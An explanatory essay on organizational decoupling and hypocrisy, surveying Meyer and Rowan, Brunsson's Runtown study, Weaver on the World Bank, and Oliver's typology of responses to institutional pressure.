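# Organizational hypocrisy: why organizations adopt policies they do not follow, and when those policies become binding

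## What are decoupling and organizational hypocrisy?

Decoupling is a term from the sociology of organizations for a lasting gap between what an organization officially says it does and what its members do from day to day. A No Smoking sign is a small example. Meyer and Rowan (1977), who introduced the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations*, noted that organizations need such signs "regardless of their enforcement" to avoid charges of negligence and, in the extreme case, to keep the state from closing the building. The sign is meant to stop people smoking, but the owner also needs it to satisfy inspectors and courts, whether or not anyone obeys it.

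In *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, Brunsson (1986) applied the related term "hypocrisy" to organizations that respond to conflicting demands by saying one thing, deciding another and doing a third. Researchers have since used the concepts of decoupling and hypocrisy to study schools, railways, charities and multinational companies.

### Policy, practice and legitimacy

A formal policy is what an organization officially says it does. The term covers written rules, programs, offices and published commitments. Meyer and Rowan called it "formal structure", meaning a blueprint made up of the chart of departments and positions and the goals and policies that tie them together. An ethics office counts as formal policy even if its staff have never written a rule, because having one signals to outsiders that somebody is looking after ethics. Practice is what people actually do. If a hospital puts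 up a poster about hand-washing, the poster is policy and how often the nurses wash their hands is practice.

Organizations care about policies that do little for the work itself partly because of legitimacy, the belief of outsiders and members that an organization is proper and deserves support. Many scholars simply repeat a definition that the sociologist Mark Suchman wrote in 1995, which describes a general perception that an entity's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of some society. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, a handbook chapter that Suchman co-wrote, shortened this to the perceived appropriateness of an organization to a social system. They left out "desirable" because it invited confusion with status and reputation. (A tax office can have plenty of legitimacy and no admirers.)

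Different audiences also judge legitimacy in different ways. Deephouse and colleagues give the example of an old food company that customers take for granted but government inspectors check regularly. They consider the customers' unthinking acceptance the more secure kind of legitimacy, because the company could fail an inspection.

Institutional pressure is pressure from rules, professions and public expectations to have certain structures, which come to look obligatory. An "institution" here is a rule or category that people treat as a fact of life, such as the idea that a doctor is the person who deals with illness. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of four decades of this research, describes three kinds of pressure. It can be coercive, for example when a government threatens sanctions or a large customer buys only from suppliers that hold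 a particular certificate. It is mimetic when managers who are unsure what to do copy an organization that seems successful. It can also be normative, for example when people who trained in the same profession bring the same ideas of proper conduct to every employer they join.

Each of these pressures affects policy and practice to different degrees. For example, a customer can ask to see a certificate much more easily than it can watch a factory floor for a year. So it helps to consider separately whether an organization has a policy and whether it does what such a policy would require. The table does this for smoking in an imaginary office.

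| | People follow the practice | People do not follow the practice |
|---|---|---|
| The organization has the policy | A No Smoking sign hangs in the office, and smokers go outside. Policy and practice match. | The sign hangs above a full ashtray. This is decoupling. |
| The organization has no policy | Nobody smokes indoors, though nobody ever wrote a rule or put up a sign. The practice exists unannounced. | There is no sign, and people smoke at their desks. Nobody has claimed otherwise. |

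The office with clean air and no sign does better on smoking than the office with the ashtray, but Meyer and Rowan's reasoning implies that it may be in a weaker position if someone complains. Its owner can tell an inspector that the office has never had smokers, but has nothing to show as evidence. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations without the expected structures lack an acceptable account of themselves, which leaves them more open to claims that they are negligent, irrational or unnecessary.

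Real organizations rarely fit squarely into one cell, because decoupling usually varies in degree and by department. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies that had all adopted policies on corporate social responsibility (what a firm does for society and the environment beyond its legal and economic duties). They rated implementation as high in seven of the firms, low to medium in five and low in five.

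### Two places where the gap can open

In policy–practice decoupling, as with the sign and the ashtray, an organization adopts a policy but its people do not carry it out. Boxenbaum and Jonsson recount a larger example from Brunsson and Olsen's early 1990s research on administrative change, which followed a radical reform at Swedish Rail. Management formally carried out the reform and expected near chaos, but the trains and the supervisors who ran them went on almost exactly as before. The operating departments had been willing to cooperate as long as the reform did not affect their work.

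In means–ends decoupling, people carry out the policy, but it does little for the goal behind it. Bromley and Powell (2012) drew this distinction in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. They argued that means–ends decoupling had become the more common and more consequential form as outsiders pressed organizations harder to bring practice into line with policy. Boxenbaum and Jonsson illustrate it with a university under pressure to be open about the quality of its teaching and research. The university sets up a system to monitor quality and runs it faithfully, so an auditor would find no gap between policy and practice, even though the university knows that the system measures quality poorly.

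Scholars use "ends" in different senses. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, measure practices such as recycling and employee diversity programs against the organization's core goals. In this sense, a theatre that recycles all its paper may still show means–ends decoupling, because recycling has little to do with putting on plays. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) measures a company's social and environmental activities by their effect on society and the environment. By that standard, the theatre's program succeeds if it reduces the waste sent to landfill. The rest of this report uses the second sense, which is more useful for judging whether a policy works.

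Such gaps are hardest to detect in an opaque field, where outsiders cannot easily see what organizations do or what results from it. People there may fall into ritual compliance, which means following required procedures whose effect on the goal is unknown or absent.

Decoupling is also narrower than "loose coupling", an older term for weak links between any parts of an organization. For example, a sales team and a warehouse that plan their weeks separately are loosely coupled. Boxenbaum and Jonsson want to reserve "decoupling" for cases where one of the two parts exists to win legitimacy, and they criticize some studies for blurring the terms.

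### What decoupling is easily confused with

An organization can fail to follow its own policy without anyone lying, though somebody may be. Brunsson pointed out that an organization can contradict itself without any one member being inconsistent, because different departments often do the talking, the deciding and the producing. A press officer who describes the company's policy on supplier inspections may believe every word, and the purchasing manager who skips the inspections may never have spoken to a journalist. Meyer and Rowan went further and held that the confidence and good faith people display in such organizations are "in no way fraudulent". They argued that staff who believe in the official structure also work informally behind it to make things turn out well.

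Crilly and colleagues give reasons to qualify that generous view. From 359 interviews with executives and outside parties, they concluded that decoupling can come about in two ways. Where outsiders knew much less than managers about what went on inside the firm, managers who saw little to gain from compliance tended to decouple on purpose ("faking it"). Where outsiders wanted incompatible things and managers disagreed among themselves about what to do, the gap between policy and practice emerged from scattered, uncoordinated local decisions ("muddling through"). A study of 17 firms cannot show how common each route is, but its findings make it unsafe to infer a motive from the gap alone. Researchers do not agree on whether the word "decoupling" implies intent. Boxenbaum and Jonsson read Meyer and Rowan as defining it as a deliberate disconnection, which would exclude muddling through. It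 seems better to use the word for the gap and to treat intent as a separate question that needs its own evidence.

Slow implementation can look identical to decoupling on any given day. A company that adopted a safety rule in March and is still training its staff in May has a gap between policy and practice, but calling it decoupled would not tell us much. The definition requires a lasting gap, although none of these papers specifies a number of months. Signs of progress help distinguish the two, such as a budget, a timetable, or a first site where people already follow the rule. Even a long gap may close through recoupling, the process by which a policy that existed on paper comes to govern practice. Recoupling sometimes depends on an internal change agent, a member of the organization who works to have the paper policy enforced.

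Lack of capacity is harder to separate from decoupling, and researchers disagree on whether to do so. Bromley and colleagues count a missing "will or capacity" among the causes of policy–practice decoupling. They interviewed the leaders of 200 charities around San Francisco, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing their first, and observed that some nonprofits lack the skills or knowledge to use such management tools. A soup kitchen that wrote a plan and then lost its only manager would count as decoupled if any lasting gap between policy and practice is enough, but not if the gap must be deliberate.

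The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of gap call for different remedies. Money and trained staff may close a gap that comes from incapacity, but will do little about one that suits the people in charge. The two are hard to tell apart in real cases because capacity is partly a choice. An organization that announces a program and then declines to fund it year after year can truthfully say that it lacks the means, but it lacks them because of its managers' decisions.

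Openly changing a policy is not decoupling. Suppose a retailer promises to publish its employees' pay by sex, does so for three years, then announces that it is dropping the promise and stops. Policy and practice match both before and after the announcement, so nothing is decoupled, though critics may be right to call this a broken promise. But if the retailer had quietly stopped collecting the figures a year before the announcement, its policy and practice would have been decoupled for that year. The same distinction applies to any commitment that an organization can rewrite by itself, including a frontier safety framework, which is an AI developer's published policy on testing its most capable models for severe risks and on what it will do at given danger levels.

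### Two meanings of "hypocrisy"

Brunsson used the word "hypocrisy" for a pattern he had observed in Swedish local government, where talk, decisions and finished projects regularly contradicted one another. He thought that organizations under inconsistent demands "have reason to be hypocritical". Organizational hypocrisy in this sense describes how an organization handles demands it cannot satisfy together. The term is not an accusation, as it would be in ordinary speech, and it leaves open whether the result is good or bad.

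Hypocrisy in the everyday sense, or perceived hypocrisy, is an audience's judgment that an organization claims to be better than it is. People can disagree about whether the same gap between word and deed is hypocritical. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a qualitative study of a cosmetics company that had won awards for sustainability, describes how employees came to judge their employer this way. The company engaged in a good deal of aspirational talk, meaning public statements of ideals that an organization does not yet live up to. Its high ambitions raised employees' moral expectations of the company, and they varied in how and when they saw a mismatch between word and deed as hypocrisy. One company is weak evidence for a general rule, but the study shows that people do not automatically see such a mismatch as hypocrisy.

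An organization can therefore be hypocritical in one sense but not the other. A town council may contradict itself for years without any voter minding, and a company that has kept every written commitment may still seem hypocritical to its staff because its advertising promised more. From here on, "organizational hypocrisy" means Brunsson's descriptive idea, and "perceived hypocrisy" means the judgment of an audience.

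## Why would an organization adopt a policy it does not follow?

Writing a policy takes time and money, and an organization that then ignores it risks being found out. In 1977, Meyer and Rowan published the classic explanation of why organizations do this anyway. Researchers who looked inside organizations had kept finding that staff broke the rules, that decisions had no effect, and that inspections were too vague to control anyone. Yet most theorists of the time, following the sociologist Max Weber, thought organizations had departments, rules and job descriptions because complicated work needs coordinating. Meyer and Rowan asked why modern societies have so much formal structure if it does so little to coordinate work.

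### Rules that come from outside

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations take much of their structure ready-made from the society around them. Ideas about what a proper organization contains come from laws, courts, professional schools and public opinion, and Meyer and Rowan called these ideas "rationalized myths". They are rationalized because they treat a purpose, such as hiring good staff, as a technical matter with a correct method. They are myths because people take the method for granted without checking whether it improves the work. A myth in this sense may still be true. Some begin as practices that worked in one setting, and laws and professional training then make them necessary or advantageous elsewhere.

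Personnel departments are one example. Psychologists developed a theory of how to select staff, professionals earned certificates in applying it, and soon all sorts of organizations had personnel departments. Economic forecasting is another example. A company may commission econometric analyses that nobody reads, understands or believes, because they reassure investors and customers. After a failure, a manager can also use them to show that the decision followed a prudent procedure.

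According to Proposition 3 of the article, organizations that build socially approved elements into their formal structure gain legitimacy, resources and better chances of survival. For example, job applicants and government agencies are more willing to trust the hiring practices of an organization with an equal opportunity program, and to work for it or fund it. Such organizations also find it easier to get loans and donations. In the extreme case, support hardly depends on results. Meyer and Rowan wrote that people and agencies go on funding schools and hospitals almost automatically, "apart from whether schools educate students, or hospitals cure patients". A large defense contractor may likewise collect its fee for following agreed procedures even if its product is ineffective.

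They offered this as a hypothesis and suggested ways to test it, such as checking whether banks lend more to firms that attach econometric projections to their plans. Some later evidence fits the hypothesis. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a 1998 study by Westphal and Zajac, which found that a corporation's share price rose when it adopted a legitimate practice, whether or not it implemented the practice. But a higher share price does not show that a corporation is more likely to survive, and Boxenbaum and Jonsson complain that researchers have done surprisingly little to confirm the theory's core causal claims.

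### Why the rules get in the way

Adopting approved structures brings an organization benefits, but following them can cause problems because general rules don't fit every case. A government curriculum may not suit the children in a particular classroom, and a conventional treatment may make little sense for a particular patient. Following the rules can also cost money without improving the service. A bus company has to run its required routes even when they have few passengers. A university that hires a Nobel Prize winner may attract grants and better students, but in the short run it gets less teaching for each dollar it spends.

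The rules also conflict with each other, because they come from different parts of society. Meyer and Rowan wrote that if you ask who decides what American schools teach, many parties, from governments down to individual teachers, may each say that they do.

A school may have pupils who cannot cope with the curriculum the government prescribes. Meyer and Rowan considered four ways an organization could respond to this kind of problem, and thought each was only a partial solution.

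The principal could refuse the curriculum and claim that the school's own methods work better. She would then have to document that they do, which is difficult, and she would give up the money and security that come with being a recognized school.

The school could also conform rigidly, teaching the curriculum to the letter and cutting itself off from the parents and employers whose needs would force exceptions. But staff and parents would soon become disillusioned with a school that could not deal with the outside world. An organization has to both conform to the rules and keep up the appearance that they work.

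She could be cynical and openly admit that the official curriculum has little to do with what happens in class. But she would then lose the benefit of having it, because a structure that its own managers call unworkable no longer makes the organization look proper.

Finally, the principal could promise reform, saying that the present arrangements do not work but a better plan is coming. Meyer and Rowan objected that a school that makes this promise admits that it is illegitimate now. This seems the weakest of their four objections, because they gave no evidence for it and an organization might be able to keep its support for quite some time by promising reform.

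### Decoupling and the logic of confidence

The remaining option is to keep the official curriculum, let teachers teach as they see fit, and avoid comparing the two. In Proposition 4, Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations of this kind decouple their structures from their activities and from each other because attempts to control the work would expose conflicts and reduce their legitimacy. Close supervision makes sense for an organization whose survival depends on efficiency, but in the imaginary school it "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". An inspector who compared every class with the curriculum would find deviations every day.

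They described several familiar habits that keep the two apart:

- Managers delegate work to professionals and stay out of the room.
- Goals become vague, or a category replaces a result. Hospitals "treat, not cure, patients", and schools "produce students, not learning".
- Data on performance disappear from view. Hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement.
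- Staff settle practical problems among themselves, often against the rules, so the ability to get along with people becomes highly valued.

(These are observations about American institutions in the 1970s, and the article gives no figures for them.)

Decoupling policy from practice has clear advantages for an organization. A school, for example, can keep its official account of itself intact whatever goes wrong in a classroom. It has fewer disputes because nobody forces incompatible programs to fit together, so it can win support from groups that want different things. Decoupling also helps explain why organizations in the same industry can look much alike on paper but differ a good deal in practice.

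Such an organization holds together through what Meyer and Rowan called the logic of confidence and good faith. Everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job properly. The principal assumes that a certified teacher is teaching, and the school board assumes that the principal would know if she were not. Meyer and Rowan listed three practices that protect this assumption, borrowed from the sociologist Erving Goffman: avoidance, discretion and overlooking. For example, the principal might rarely visit the classroom, say nothing about what she sees there, and treat an odd set of marks as a slip. Their Proposition 5 is that the more an organization owes its structure to outside myths, the more elaborately it displays confidence, satisfaction and good faith, both to its own members and to outsiders.

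Inspection threatens all of this because it may uncover embarrassing facts, and merely sending an inspector implies that somebody might be incompetent or dishonest, which lowers morale. So Proposition 6 is that these organizations try to minimize inspection and evaluation, both by their own managers and by outsiders. They may still conduct inspections as a formality, since society expects those too.

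Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments often accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because doing so is more stable and certain for them than checking. When they do evaluate, they may have other motives. Meyer and Rowan observed that the US federal government usually evaluated social programs it only partly controlled, but not those it ran entirely by itself. They thought it did this partly to undercut the state, local and private bodies that had been managing social services.

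Meyer and Rowan argued in their 1977 article that this good faith is "in no way fraudulent" because believers also put in real work behind the scenes. A teacher who believes in her school, for example, will stay late to help a pupil whom the curriculum has left behind. Meyer and Rowan thought such confidence might even be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts when the official rules do not suit the job. Boxenbaum and Jonsson are less generous, and come close to describing a confidence trick when they write that organizations that decouple must avoid close inspection or else be "exposed as frauds".

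Readers also tend to forget that Meyer and Rowan explicitly took no position on whether such organizations are good or bad for society overall. They accepted that decoupling can make organizations ineffective by shielding work from any test of efficiency. But they thought that binding people to act in good faith toward larger purposes might achieve more in the long run than tight control of daily tasks. Both can happen in the same school. The lack of inspection protects the good teacher who drops an unsuitable lesson as well as the bad teacher who has stopped preparing lessons, and the two look the same from the outside.

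### Where decoupling should occur

The argument applies more to some organizations than to others. Meyer and Rowan proposed a continuum from production organizations, which use well-understood methods to make things that outsiders can easily evaluate, to institutionalized organizations, whose success depends on the confidence they win by conforming to accepted rules. Car makers are fairly near the production end, because customers and governments can inspect each car and even discredit it through legal action, which, Meyer and Rowan noted, "cannot as easily discredit a high school graduate".

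An organization's place on this continuum affects what its managers gain from checking the work. If a car factory ignores its own quality procedures, the faults show up in the cars and buyers can go elsewhere, so managers have good reason to make sure the procedures are followed. A school cannot easily prove its worth by its output, so its support depends on having the right teachers, courses and certificates. Checking the work closely would put that support at risk and gain the school little. Decoupling should therefore be common in schools, research units and government bureaus, and rarer in factories. Meyer and Rowan noted that even firms in competitive markets have units, such as safety departments, whose contribution to output nobody can measure well. A single firm could therefore control its assembly line tightly and run a largely ceremonial safety office.

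Organizations and the people around them often redefine a product in ways that make it harder to inspect. According to Meyer and Rowan, American schools once provided fairly specific training, which others evaluated by strict standards of efficiency, and later moved to vaguer services, which others evaluated by certification. The organizations in a field can therefore be partly responsible for how hard their work is to inspect, which does not always depend on the technology alone.

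DiMaggio and Powell (1983) gave the best-known explanation of why the same policies turn up in so many organizations at once. They argued that within a highly structured field, individual efforts to deal rationally with uncertainty and constraint often make organizations more alike. The coercive, mimetic and normative pressures described earlier come from their article. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture about the article, Powell (2023) restated when the argument applies. Fierce competition on performance will make organizations similar by itself. Without it, organizations in a well-structured field may still converge if they face common regulation, if success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or if they are sites of professional projects or certification. Powell also listed criticisms he would make if he reviewed the article today, including that coercive pressure sounds much like resource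 dependence, an older idea that organizations comply with those who control what they need.

### Does the theory make organizations too passive?

Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, found an ambiguity at the center of the 1977 argument. If people take for granted that a structure is effective and necessary, they should act on it, so there would be no decoupling. If they know that it is only for show, it is hard to see how it keeps its value as a symbol. The logic of confidence is a partial reply, because people who avoid looking can go on believing, and outsiders may take for granted what insiders privately doubt. This works only as long as the knowledge that the structure is for show does not spread far. Tolbert and Zucker also noted that the research available in 1994 could not show whether organizations regularly decoupled their structures, or whether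 the resources they gained outweighed the cost of creating them.

A more common complaint is that the theory portrays organizations as merely absorbing whatever society expects of them. Tolbert and Zucker quote Christine Oliver, who in 1991 objected to an "overly passive and conforming depiction of organizations" and proposed that organizations respond in ways ranging from conformity to active manipulation. The complaint has persisted. *Speaking for Human Being* (2024), an essay on the state of the theory, lists the absence of politics and power among critics' main charges.

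The 1977 article is less open to this charge than its reputation suggests. Meyer and Rowan called it "misleading" to see organizations as merely domesticated by the state, and wrote that powerful ones try to build their own goals and procedures into society as rules. In their main example, car makers help create demand for particular roads and fuels, and other forms of transport then have to adapt to these. Car makers also try to influence the public's idea of a desirable car, the legal standards for a satisfactory one, and the court rulings on when a car is good enough for its maker to avoid liability. On a smaller scale, school administrators who invent a new training program try to get it recognized in educational theory and government requirements. If they succeed, they can continue the program because the authorities require it.

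Still, the critics have a point, because none of the article's six numbered propositions concerns organizations that shape the rules, and the article does not explain how such power affects decoupling. Its own example suggests that a company that helped write a standard may find it easy to obey, because it could fit the standard to what it was already doing. A close match between policy and practice at a powerful firm may therefore show only that the firm helped write the rules, whereas a gap at a small firm with no say in them may show that they suit its work badly.

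## How can an organization satisfy demands that contradict each other?

Meyer and Rowan noticed that the rules organizations take from outside often conflict. Brunsson built a theory on such conflicts in his 1986 article and a 1989 book, *The Organization of Hypocrisy*. Powerful groups may expect a company to make high profits and also to provide many jobs, good working conditions and little pollution. Companies can sometimes avoid these conflicts by choosing markets where demands are compatible, or by persuading the public that profit should be their only goal. But a town council has to deal with everyone who lives in the town.

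### Talk, decisions and products

Brunsson counted an organization's talk and decisions as outputs, along with products such as the schools and roads by which most people judge a town. Talk includes speeches, interviews, advertisements, and documents such as policy statements and annual reports. Decisions matter to outsiders even before anyone acts on them, because they indicate what an organization prefers and that it can make up its mind. An organization can therefore answer one group with talk, another with a decision and a third with a product.

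An organization can respond to contradictory demands with statements and decisions when acting on all of them would be too difficult or expensive. A town with money for one building can't put up two, but its politicians can speak in favor of twenty and formally approve several, as long as the town doesn't have to build them all.

Brunsson's main example is a Swedish city he called Runtown. Its voters strongly demanded large investments, but the city could afford only one.

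| When | What happened | Kind of output | Whose demand it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the election | The leading politicians ranked 44 investments, with a new school at the top. In the campaign they said the city would build it as soon as possible. | Talk | Voters who wanted the school |
| A few weeks after the election | The same politicians wrote a new list and put the school next to last. In last place was a project they had formally approved before the election. | Talk | Supporters of the projects that moved up |
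| One month later | They passed a budget with two projects from the top of the new list and two from the bottom. It left out both the school and the project they had already approved. | Decision | Supporters of those four projects |
| The following year | The city built a new Town Hall and nothing else from the plans. | Product | People who wanted a Town Hall |

Brunsson wrote only that the projects reflected different interests, so the last column is partly inference about whose interests those were. He suggested that the Town Hall suited the people who got it built, since administrators who can ignore political debates are free to follow their own preferences. Supporters of the project approved before the election also benefited for a time, because they got a formal decision in their favor.

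After the election, the politicians went on writing lists and budgets that they mostly didn't carry out. This fits Brunsson's account better than the explanation that they simply lied about the school to win votes, although that could explain the first list. But his account depends on the talk having satisfied the school's supporters, and he did not report whether it did.

He found a similar pattern in Björn Rombach's 1984 study of municipalities under pressure to provide more services without raising taxes. The municipalities discussed ways to become more efficient, carried out none of them, and increased both taxes and services. They responded to demands for savings with talk and some budget decisions, while providing the services people wanted.

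### Organizations built to act and organizations built to disagree

Brunsson contrasted two extreme types, the action organization and the political organization. A factory is close to the action type. It hires people who will work toward common goals, and its managers settle disputes by rank. When they want something done, they do best to consider only one or two options and dwell on the benefits. Brunsson thought this a good way to get people to act, even if it sounds like a poor way to decide, because workers who have heard the case against a plan are less likely to commit to it.

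A parliament is close to the political type. It recruits people because they disagree, and its opposition's job is to criticize and to propose alternatives that nobody expects it to carry out. Discussing problems suits a parliament better than choosing solutions, since a solution will usually offend somebody. Problems that nobody can solve, such as crime, are particularly attractive because members can debate them endlessly and no one can reasonably demand an answer.

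Textbook methods of rational decision-making also suit political organizations, because stating objectives, listing alternatives and weighing their consequences gives every group a chance to express its view. Brunsson thought this might explain why organizations put so much effort into budgeting even though researchers had found that it had little influence on where resources went. But members of political organizations become gloomy, because they spend their days discussing what is wrong and rarely see anything change.

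Real organizations mix both types. Brunsson argued that the political side tends to grow, partly because it helps organizations survive. He pointed out that universities, churches and states have lasted for centuries, while industrial companies have very short lives on average. This is weak evidence, since states can collect taxes and use force, which may have more to do with their long lives than any ability to satisfy contradictory demands.

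### Keeping politics away from action

An organization that has to both argue and get things done needs to keep the arguments from interfering with the work. Brunsson identified four ways to do this, mostly from watching Runtown over eight years.

An organization can satisfy them at different times. The city of Runtown alternated between quarrelsome and cooperative periods a couple of times during the 1970s. In quarrelsome periods the parties debated and voted, and the city carried out almost nothing. It once decided to construct a building and then decided not to, which Brunsson called an elegant way to represent different opinions. In cooperative periods the politicians played down their disagreements and sounded each other out instead of voting, and projects got going. Neither kind of period lasted, because people became frustrated with the inaction when the parties quarreled and with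 the lack of opportunities to disagree when they cooperated.

Politicians can also quarrel about some issues and cooperate on others. Tax rates and welfare payments suit quarrels because a bare majority can put the result into effect. Town planning needs much wider agreement. Runtown waited seven years to expand. A majority always favored growth in one direction, but that direction kept changing, and work began only when almost everyone agreed.

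A third method is for an organization to present itself differently to different outsiders. Brunsson's examples of this came from Swedish local government in general. Politicians negotiated with industrial companies in closed special committees, where they were supposed to set party conflict aside. Before elections, when they faced unorganized voters, they displayed their differences. If organized groups protested or occupied a site, the politicians united and relied on their civil servants' arguments.

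Finally, an organization can give the arguing and the work to different parts of itself. The city council debates in public, while smaller committees and the administration do the work in private. Some Runtown politicians who sat on both the council and the city's executive voted for a decision in the executive and against the same decision in the council. They felt that the executive was there to act and the council was there to show where people disagreed.

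When the work is divided this way, either the politicians or the administrators can start. If politicians decide first and then instruct administrators, they have plenty of room to argue, but administrators who dislike the decision can often resist it. If administrators start and then ask politicians to approve what they have done or want to do, there is less to argue about and the work is more likely to get done. Brunsson expected organizations to let politicians go first when the task was simple, such as paying out money, or when nobody really wanted the action. He suspected that researchers are more bothered by decisions nobody carries out than the politicians who made them are.

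### Can a promise make action less likely?

Brunsson's strongest claim is that talk can make the opposite action easier, rather than simply being disconnected from it. He made the point briefly in the 1986 article, writing that "a compensating ideology in another direction" makes it easier to produce something controversial. He noted that a liberal government had carried out the most extensive socialization of Swedish industry, after 44 years of socialist government. Presumably business owners were less alarmed because that government spoke up for private enterprise.

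By 2003 Brunsson had generalized this, claiming that "talk or decisions in one direction decrease the likelihood of corresponding actions", and that actions make matching talk and decisions less likely. In *Dilemmas of Global Governance*, a paper on international organizations, Lipson (2006) named this relationship "counter-coupling". Lipson noted that Brunsson had discussed it in the 1989 book but did not clearly distinguish it from decoupling until the 2002 edition.

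Suppose residents want their council to clean up a polluted river. The council adopts an ambitious plan, which satisfies the residents, and the factory owners who would have to pay for the clean-up see no need to object because nothing is happening. The plan has removed the pressure that might have forced the council to act. A council's actions can also affect which plans it announces. If it has just let a factory expand, it has a good reason to announce a river plan, which it would have little need to do if it had already cleaned the river.

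This contradicts the ordinary view that talk leads to action. *Talk action dynamics*, a paper on companies' statements about social responsibility, describes a widespread expectation that people and organizations will live up to what they have said, and some scholars think that even empty public promises can lead to action. The views differ on how the council's promise to clean the river affects the chance that it will do so. On the ordinary view, the promise raises the chance. If talk and action are merely decoupled, the promise has no effect. If Brunsson is right about compensation, it lowers the chance.

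The effect of an organization's talk may depend on its audience. Brunsson accepted that talk inside an organization can mobilize people and coordinate their work. For *No action without talk*, von Billerbeck (2020) interviewed staff of the United Nations' peacekeeping department and concluded that much of the talk there was meant for the staff themselves. They often had to choose between equally proper obligations, such as including people with bad human rights records in peace negotiations or insisting on justice. Talk that played down these conflicts reassured them, made them less afraid of risk and strengthened their loyalty, but it also took up time and could make them less critical of their own work. The same announcement could therefore calm outsiders and prompt employees to act, and its overall effect would depend on which of these was stronger.

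Lipson's example of compensation shows how difficult the claim is to prove. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the UN Security Council authorized a larger peacekeeping force, but member states then declined to provide the troops. Lipson argued that the resolution had relieved the pressure on them to act. But they might have refused to send troops even without the resolution. Lipson also cites better evidence, an argument by the political scientist Michael Barnett that the UN passed over a more limited but feasible American plan because it would have made a less impressive announcement. If Barnett is right, the resolution replaced a plan that could have been carried out.

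### The World Bank and the hypocrisy trap

In *Hypocrisy Trap* (2008), the political scientist Catherine Weaver applied the theory to the World Bank, which lends governments money for development. She spent several years on field research, including interviews, to explain why the Bank's talk, decisions and actions differed. She focused on the Bank's campaign for good governance and against corruption, and on a reorganization called the Strategic Compact.

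In Runtown, contradiction looks like a fairly comfortable way to keep everyone's support. Weaver's book adds that exposed hypocrisy can threaten an organization's legitimacy and even its survival. Yet she found that hypocrisy is difficult to get rid of because of the way change happens in a complex international organization, and this is the trap in her title. Brunsson's reasoning suggests one way the trap could work. A reform begins as talk and decisions, so an organization that announces one to answer a charge of hypocrisy may only be giving its critics more talk.

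Weaver looked for the sources of the Bank's hypocrisy in its internal culture as well as in the politics around it. If the staff's habits and beliefs help maintain the gap between what the Bank says and what it does, agreement among outsiders would not be enough to close it. Brunsson's theory might suggest otherwise, because it starts from what outsiders demand. A study of one organization can't show how common the trap is, but it gives a reason to doubt that embarrassment alone will cure hypocrisy.

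### What would count against the theory?

Every organization sometimes fails to do what it says, so a theory that explains such mismatches risks explaining everything. For example, Government Executive's *Organizational Hypocrisy* (2006), a column about the US government's response to Hurricane Katrina, applied Brunsson's term to the federal disaster agency. It said that hypocrisy occurs in every organization, whenever decisions and actions conflict with earlier ideals, values or performance measures. By that definition, a relief agency that did its best and failed would be hypocritical, although nobody had demanded slow relief.

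Scholars have also stretched the idea. Lipson pointed out that when Stephen Krasner applied it to national sovereignty in 1999, he meant a deliberate choice by rulers, which Brunsson's version does not require. Brunsson's 1986 article can also explain a council's behavior whether or not the council does what it says. If it does, it may be in one of its cooperative periods, and if it doesn't, it is reflecting conflicting demands.

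The best defense against circular reasoning is to check for the conditions the theory names. According to Lipson's earlier paper *Peacekeeping* (2002), organizations should be most prone to hypocrisy if they face conflicting demands, exist largely to represent opposing views, and have no accepted way to measure their performance. A researcher therefore has to establish what outsiders want before looking at the gap between policy and practice. Otherwise it is too easy to find a gap and conclude that conflicting demands must have caused it.

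One could test whether conflicting demands cause gaps between what organizations say and what they do by comparing towns whose voters and funders broadly agree with towns where they are badly divided. If the gaps were just as large in the towns where they agree, conflicting demands would not be the cause, and incompetence or lack of money might explain the gaps instead.

The compensation claim needs a stricter test. If it is right, protest should die down after a promise, so evidence that protest usually grew because people held the council to its word would count against Brunsson. Stronger evidence against him would be that councils that promised a school built one more often than similar councils that faced the same demand and promised nothing. The councils would also need similar finances, since some may promise a school because they can already afford it and others because they can't.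 The Runtown study can't settle this, because nobody knows what the city would have built if its politicians had never mentioned the school.

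## What else can an organization do under outside pressure?

An organization under outside pressure can adopt a policy and ignore it, but it can also obey, negotiate, refuse openly or try to change what outsiders want. Christine Oliver's 1991 article *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* classifies these options into five strategies, ordered roughly from passive to active, with three tactics for each. Oliver objected to the view that organizations passively conform. The examples in the table are about an imaginary hotel chain under pressure to use less water.

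| Strategy | Tactic | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiesce | Habit | Following a norm without thinking about it | Staff fix dripping taps because hotels always have. |
| | Imitate | Copying other organizations | The chain copies a successful rival's towel policy. |
| | Comply | Knowingly obeying a rule | It fits the low-flow showers that the law requires. |
| Compromise | Balance | Finding a middle way between several groups | It sets a target that campaigners and guests can both accept. |
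| | Pacify | Meeting minimum demands and soothing critics | It fits the cheapest legal showers and invites campaigners to see them. |
| | Bargain | Asking for something in return | It offers to save water if the city delays a price rise. |
| Avoid | Conceal | Hiding nonconformity behind an appearance of conformity | It publishes a water plan that it does not mean to carry out. |
| | Buffer | Shielding the work from outside contact | It keeps visitors out of the laundries, which use the most water. |
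| | Escape | Leaving the activity or place where the pressure applies | It sells its hotels in dry regions. |
| Defy | Dismiss | Ignoring the demand | It leaves its old showers in place because nobody enforces the rule. |
| | Challenge | Contesting the demand | It argues in court that the rule is unreasonable. |
| | Attack | Denouncing those who make the demand | It publicly calls the water authority incompetent. |
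| Manipulate | Co-opt | Bringing critics or powerful outsiders inside | It gives a leading campaigner a seat on its board. |
| | Influence | Changing the standards that others apply | It lobbies for a looser definition of efficient water use. |
| | Control | Dominating those who apply the pressure | It takes over the body that certifies hotels. |

Decoupling is a form of avoidance, carried out by concealing and buffering. Organizations often do both, as when a school adopts the official curriculum and keeps inspectors out of its classrooms. But an organization can buffer without making a false claim. A hotel that lets nobody into its laundry may be saving all the water it promised to save, so secrecy alone doesn't prove that policy and practice differ.

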